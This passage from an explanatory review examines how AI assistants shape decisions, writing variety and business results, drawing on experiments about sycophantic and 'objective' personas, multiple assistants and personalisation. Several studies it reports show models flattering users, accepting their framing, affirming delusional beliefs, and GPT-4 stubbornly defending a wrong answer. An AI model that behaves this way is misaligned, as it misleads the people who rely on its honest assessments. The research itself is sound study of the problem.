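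Their study measured what models recommend, not what managers decide after reading the advice. Managers can reject it, combine it with what they know about their customers, or use the assistant to find objections to a plan they already have. They also tend to reveal which option they prefer. Given Conlon and Schwardmann's findings on supportive arguments, a manager who leans towards low prices would probably get more arguments for them than a test with no stated preference suggests. Sycophancy might then preserve some differences between companies, although not because the advice fits each company better.

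### Results in real businesses

The most useful evidence would come from businesses that gave some people an assistant, withheld it from others and measured the effect on sales, profits or customers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which small business owners in Kenya could get advice from an AI. On average, the AI had no effect on their performance. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well benefited, but those who had been doing badly tended to do worse when they followed its suggestions.

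An average effect near zero can therefore hide large changes. If an assistant raises profits by $100 a month for the stronger half of a group of businesses and lowers them by $100 for the weaker half, the average stays the same but the gap between the halves grows by $200. A lender or charity that looked only at the average would conclude that the assistant was harmless, even though it had reduced profits for half of the businesses.

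This is the reverse of the BCG shoe task, where the weaker consultants seemed to gain most. The difference may lie in what each group had to do with the AI's answer. In the shoe task, the text was the finished product, so a weaker consultant could submit GPT-4's draft and receive a high grade. To profit from a marketing plan, a shopkeeper has to judge which suggestions suit their customers, pay for them and carry them out, and an experienced owner is likely to be better at all of this. The clothing case fits this explanation, because success there depended on choosing the right brand and AI lowered accuracy.

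Research on customer support is more positive. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that AI assistance raised support staff's productivity, mostly among the less skilled, with little effect on the most skilled. Here too the AI's suggestion was close to the finished work, since staff could often send it with few changes. Support staff also answer many similar questions and hear quickly when an answer doesn't help, while an entrepreneur who changes prices may wait months to learn whether the change worked.

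A wider 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this distinction. They found that combining people with AI produced larger gains in creating content than in making decisions. Many business projects involve both. A consultant may use an assistant to decide which brand a client should back and then to write the presentation, and an improvement in the presentation is much easier to see than one in the decision.

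Companies' incentives may also affect the results. BCG assesses its consultants on the quality of work they deliver by a deadline, and doesn't reward them for finishing early. Even so, those with AI spent less time on the clothing case and made more mistakes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that the effects could differ substantially in workplaces that reward speed. An employee whose bonus depends on how many reports they complete would have even less reason to reread the interviews once the assistant had produced a convincing answer from the spreadsheet.

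## What reduces the influence, and at what cost

### Less agreeable assistants

The simplest way to make an assistant less sycophantic is to change its standing instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The baseline had no extra instructions. The "objective" persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The softly sycophantic persona acknowledged the user's view before gently raising concerns, and the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

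| Result | Objective | Baseline | Softly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Told both sides of the same conflict they were not in the wrong | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Correct on general knowledge, unchallenged | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct on common misconceptions, after repeated challenges | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
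| Discussions that left people less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Average gain in email quality (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The first four rows come from automated tests. The model had the same amount of knowledge under each persona, so the instructions mainly changed how it used that knowledge when someone objected. They didn't remove sycophancy. When a user claimed to like a piece of work, the objective persona's feedback became more positive in 65% of the comparisons that showed a difference, compared with 95% for the baseline. A figure of 50% would mean no effect.

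The last two rows come from experiments with people. In one, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective persona was instructed to stay respectful, but participants rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. The objective persona also scored lower than the baseline on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic persona did significantly better than the baseline, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy gains a developer little.

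People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, whichever persona the assistant had. They lost confidence more often with the objective persona, but this happened in only about 20 of its discussions (14%), and the overall difference between the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

In the other experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, then revised them after feedback from the AI. Users of the objective persona added about 15 words on average and baseline users about 9, but the final emails were equally good. The emails were short and improved by only 0.3 points on average, so any benefit from better feedback would have been hard to detect.

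The objective persona measurably lowered approval, and its clearest benefit appeared only in automated tests. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it, because the instructions changed both. If the tone was the problem, developers could change it and lose less approval while keeping the accuracy.

People also preferred agreement when they discussed their own relationships. In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. According to a Korean account of the experiment, Lee's *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learnt more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary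 chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

People can feel they have learnt something when they haven't, and Hall and Hart didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. People may have written longer replies because they were thinking more deeply or because they were defending themselves. Each person also had only one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they would come to value a challenging chatbot after months of use.

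Less agreement could benefit some users much more. Lee also describes a test by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who simulated 1,280 conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs in order to please the user cut affirming replies by 73.8%, and adding a step where the model checked its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, so the test doesn't show whether these changes would make anyone safer.

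### Asking more than one assistant

A second assistant might point out what the first left out, or give different users different ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mathematics and writing.

In the mathematics experiment, people attempted two problems, and some then had a five-minute lesson on each. The lesson came from a tutor, two simulated fellow students or all three, and every role ran on GPT-5.2. One student made arithmetic mistakes and the other misunderstood concepts, which participants knew in advance. After a minute of Tetris, everyone solved two similar problems without help.

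| Lesson | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | about 42% |
| Two fellow students | about 48% |
| Tutor | about 59% |
| Tutor and two fellow students | about 65% |

The full group did best, but its lead over the tutor alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). Kumar and colleagues wanted about 600 participants but kept 315, because nearly half of those they recruited failed checks on attention and authenticity. The tutor clearly helped compared with no lesson and no feedback.

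Participants rated the student who made arithmetic mistakes more harshly than the one who misunderstood concepts. Calculation errors are easier to see. Similarly, people checking company figures caught most typos but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A panel of assistants may therefore be more useful for helping people notice careless mistakes than faulty reasoning.

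In the writing experiment, 247 people wrote a short argument and a short creative piece, with five minutes for each. Some worked alone, some used either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some used both, with each assistant given a different job. For the argument, one assistant raised counterarguments while the other checked the logic and evidence. Using one assistant raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and using two raised it by 0.23, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

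To measure variety, the researchers had a model extract the main points of each essay and compared those, which reduces the tendency of longer texts to look more alike. The average similarity between points was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Two assistants seemed to preserve the variety that one removed, but the direct comparison between them was not quite significant (p = 0.065). The two-assistant setup also combined two models and gave them specialised roles, so one model playing both roles might have worked as well.

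More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants than with one, and they found the pair less helpful. One participant said that suggestions popping up from both made it harder to focus.

For estimates, the value of a second or third assistant depends on how often the assistants make the same mistakes. If *k* assistants are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *c*, averaging their answers changes the typical error by a factor of

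√([1 + (k − 1)c] / k)

Averaging the answers of three equally accurate assistants would reduce the typical error by 42% if their errors were unrelated, but by only 7% if the correlation between their errors were 0.8. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so a user who treats three matching replies as independent confirmation will be too confident. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, compares the gains in accuracy from adding advisers with the added pressure to conform.

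### Choosing which part a person does

A team can change which part of the work it gives to assistants instead of adding more of them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, split short-story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different contributor did each step and passed the result on. Some chains consisted of six people, and others of six separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model.

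Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. Variety, measured as one minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the AI chains and 0.53 for the human ones. The researchers then put people in charge of one kind of step in an otherwise automated chain:

| Step done by people | Variety of the final stories |
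|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Reviewers added no detectable variety compared with the all-AI chains. They could only comment, and the AI made few of the changes they asked for. People who revised the story made the final edits, so no later step could undo their changes.

First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft, but AI revision then reduced variety by 0.04 in the first case and by 0.08 in the second. In the all-AI chains, the models mostly reworded and elaborated the existing text, so they may have kept the events of a human plan while removing a human writer's style. This agrees with the earlier experiment on metaphors, in which a collection stayed varied after AI polishing as long as people had supplied the ideas.

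Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best compromise because they found that it preserved the creativity of AI writing, while human revision lowered it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on variety. Stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity (4.54) and stories that people reviewed had the highest (5.33), but with about 24 chains per condition, none of the differences between the four roles was significant. Human planning also didn't differ reliably from the all-human chains, so it may still have lowered the creativity of AI writing somewhat.

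Planning looks better once human time is taken into account. Each chain needed one person to plan but two to revise, because there were two rounds of revision, and the difference in variety between planning and revising was not significant (p = 0.06). People also enjoyed reviewing less than writing, so an employer who automates everything except the final check may leave people with the least enjoyable job and the least influence over how varied the work is.

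The results may differ for someone who works on a story from start to finish. In the experiment, people who planned a story never saw the draft, so they couldn't reject it or ask for another.

### Models that adapt to each writer

If one shared model makes people write alike, giving each person a model that learns from their own writing might prevent this. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out mathematically when it would. They describe a writer's style by how often each linguistic feature appears, such as a favourite word or type of sentence. Each time people use the model, their style moves a little towards a mixture:

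target style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

Here λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete adoption of the model's style). If everyone uses the same unchanging model, all writers eventually reach their targets, and any difference between two people's preferred styles shrinks to 1 − λ of its original size. At λ = 0.6, 40% of the difference remains.

If everyone conforms equally, retraining the shared model on its users' writing doesn't change this percentage. It changes the style people converge on, but not how much their writing differs from one another's.

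A personalised model learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. Let ρ be the user's share. In the long run, the model's style is ρ times the user's style plus 1 − ρ times the average style. When we compare two users, the average cancels out, so the difference between their models is ρ times the difference between their styles. Putting this into the formula for the target gives

remaining difference = (1 − λ) × preferred difference + λρ × remaining difference

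and therefore

remaining difference ÷ preferred difference = (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ)

With λ still at 0.6, 40% of the difference remains when ρ is 0, 57% when ρ is 0.5 and all of it when ρ is 1. In simulations with 100 writers, Thejaswi and colleagues found that full personalisation left about three times as much variety as no personalisation.

The model also explains why writers might not protect this variety by themselves. Suppose that everyone gets a benefit *b* from writing in the familiar style of the model, pays a cost *c* for abandoning their own style, and gains θ from standing out. If b is larger than 2θ, self-interested writers and a planner who wanted the best for the whole group would choose

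λ (self-interested) = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)
λ (best for the group) = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

The planner counts θ, which measures how much people care about standing out, twice because a distinctive writer also makes everyone else more distinctive by comparison. With invented values of 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for θ, people choose a conformity level of 0.5, but 0.33 would be best for the group. If people don't care about standing out, θ is zero and the two levels are the same, so greater similarity does no harm.

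These results depend on the strong assumptions that preferred styles never change and that only the model influences writers. Nobody has estimated λ or ρ from real users. The theory covers style but not ideas, so a personalised assistant could preserve one applicant's long sentences and another's jokes while suggesting the same story about a violin to both.

Full personalisation preserves variety in the formula because the model writes exactly as its user would. This is harmless for punctuation but risky for opinions and estimates, where repeating the user's own view adds no information and may make them more confident in it. The user information needed for personalisation can also increase sycophancy, as it did in the Meta study when models had a profile of the user. It might be safer for a model to learn how a person writes without learning what they want to hear, but the two are hard to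 separate when the model learns both from the same conversations.

### Answering before the advice arrives

Users can also commit to an answer before they read the assistant's, to protect their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes an interface that hides the model's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a level of confidence. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first answer.

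Recording an answer before seeing the AI's advice gives people something to compare it with, but they may selectively recall information that supports their own figure, just as they may with the model's. Existing experiments show that advice can still influence people who have recorded an answer. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated every image unaided before they saw the AI's figure, and the average advice weight calculated from the individual cases was still 0.51. Everyone in that experiment made a first estimate, so it can't show whether the AI's influence would have been stronger without one.

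Delaying an AI's suggestions didn't prevent anchoring in the experiment on plastic pollution either. People who saw the suggestions late ended up almost as close to them as people who saw them early.

How much time it takes to answer before consulting the assistant depends on how complete that answer has to be. GPT-4 saved BCG's consultants only about seven minutes on the clothing case, so a consultant who worked out a full answer before opening the chatbot would save no time. Writing down a provisional choice and one reason takes seconds, but gives much less protection against evidence that the consultant has not yet read. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such measures for choices with a right answer. People who write with an assistant want to work without interruption, and would probably find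 a compulsory pause before every suggestion intolerable.

A stricter approach never shows the person the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends that people and AI judge each case separately, with a human approving the final choice. It argues that ordinary advice falls short because people can't distinguish good advice from bad well enough and, overall, rely on advice too little. People can defer to AI and still underuse it. In the Wharton experiment, people who accepted most of the chatbot's answers still left it closed on nearly half of the puzzles.

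In a hypothetical example, a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 80% correctly, with unrelated errors. Both are right 56% of the time, both are wrong 6% of the time, and they disagree on the remaining 38%. If a second person, also right 70% of the time, settles the disagreements without seeing either answer, overall accuracy is 56% + 0.7 × 38%, or about 83%. That is slightly better than the AI alone, but it requires a second person to answer 38% of the questions. The gain disappears if people and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong.

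### Making answers easier to check

Explaining an AI's answer often makes people trust it more, whether or not it is right. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only when they made checking the answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A calculation that the user can follow line by line may be more likely to do this than three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

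Other additions have more promising results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but ..."), and rejected more wrong answers when the assistant listed its sources. But sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, so users may be replacing one kind of scrutiny with another. Questions that prompted users to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims.

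Tools outside the conversation can also help. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong, but that verification tools could restore some scepticism (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A plainer style might have a similar effect, though it would probably make the assistant less appealing.

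These aids work only if people use them. People have more reason to use them when they lose something by making mistakes, as the paid participants did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

### When one remedy worsens another effect

Lee suggests two habits that have no drawbacks: asking for the strongest objection first, and listing the options without revealing the preferred one. The second removes the cue for sycophancy. If the manager asks how long the website move will take without mentioning their own estimate of 60 days, they get the model's own estimate of 90 and can average the two properly. The manager should still describe the website, because the estimate would be worse without those details.

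But if every manager asks neutrally, those with similar projects all get much the same figure. Reducing sycophancy therefore makes people's estimates more alike, according to the earlier formula for their spread, 1 − w + ws. If users move halfway towards the advice (w = 0.5) and the model's leaning towards them, s, falls from 0.5 to 0, the share of the original spread that remains falls from 75% to 50%. If they also trust the less agreeable model less, and w falls to 0.3, the share falls only to 70%. The lower ratings that Naveed and Fain found for their objective persona could therefore limit both its usefulness and its influence.

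A firmer assistant might also persuade people more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People argued less with the supposed AI and were persuaded more, apparently because they thought it couldn't be persuaded itself. Arguing makes people produce reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. When the researchers said that the AI could change its mind, people argued more and its advantage shrank. An assistant known for never backing down could therefore meet less resistance, although the experiments didn't compare a firm assistant with a compliant one.

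Naveed and Fain's discussions offer a partial check. Their objective persona didn't change opinions more often than the others, but compared with the baseline it moved people towards disagreeing with the policy statements. If most participants began by agreeing, this may be the ordinary effect of hearing objections. The model may also have been drawing people towards a view its responses favoured, which would be a step towards homogenisation.

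Firmness is also harmful when the user is right. GPT-4 defended the wrong clothing brand when consultants questioned it, and would have been more useful if it had changed its answer. Naveed and Fain's challenge test can't detect this fault because its simulated users always argued for a wrong answer. A model that ignored every objection would score well. A better test would have users argue for the right answer as often as for a wrong one, and count both the good corrections the assistant rejects and the bad ones it accepts.
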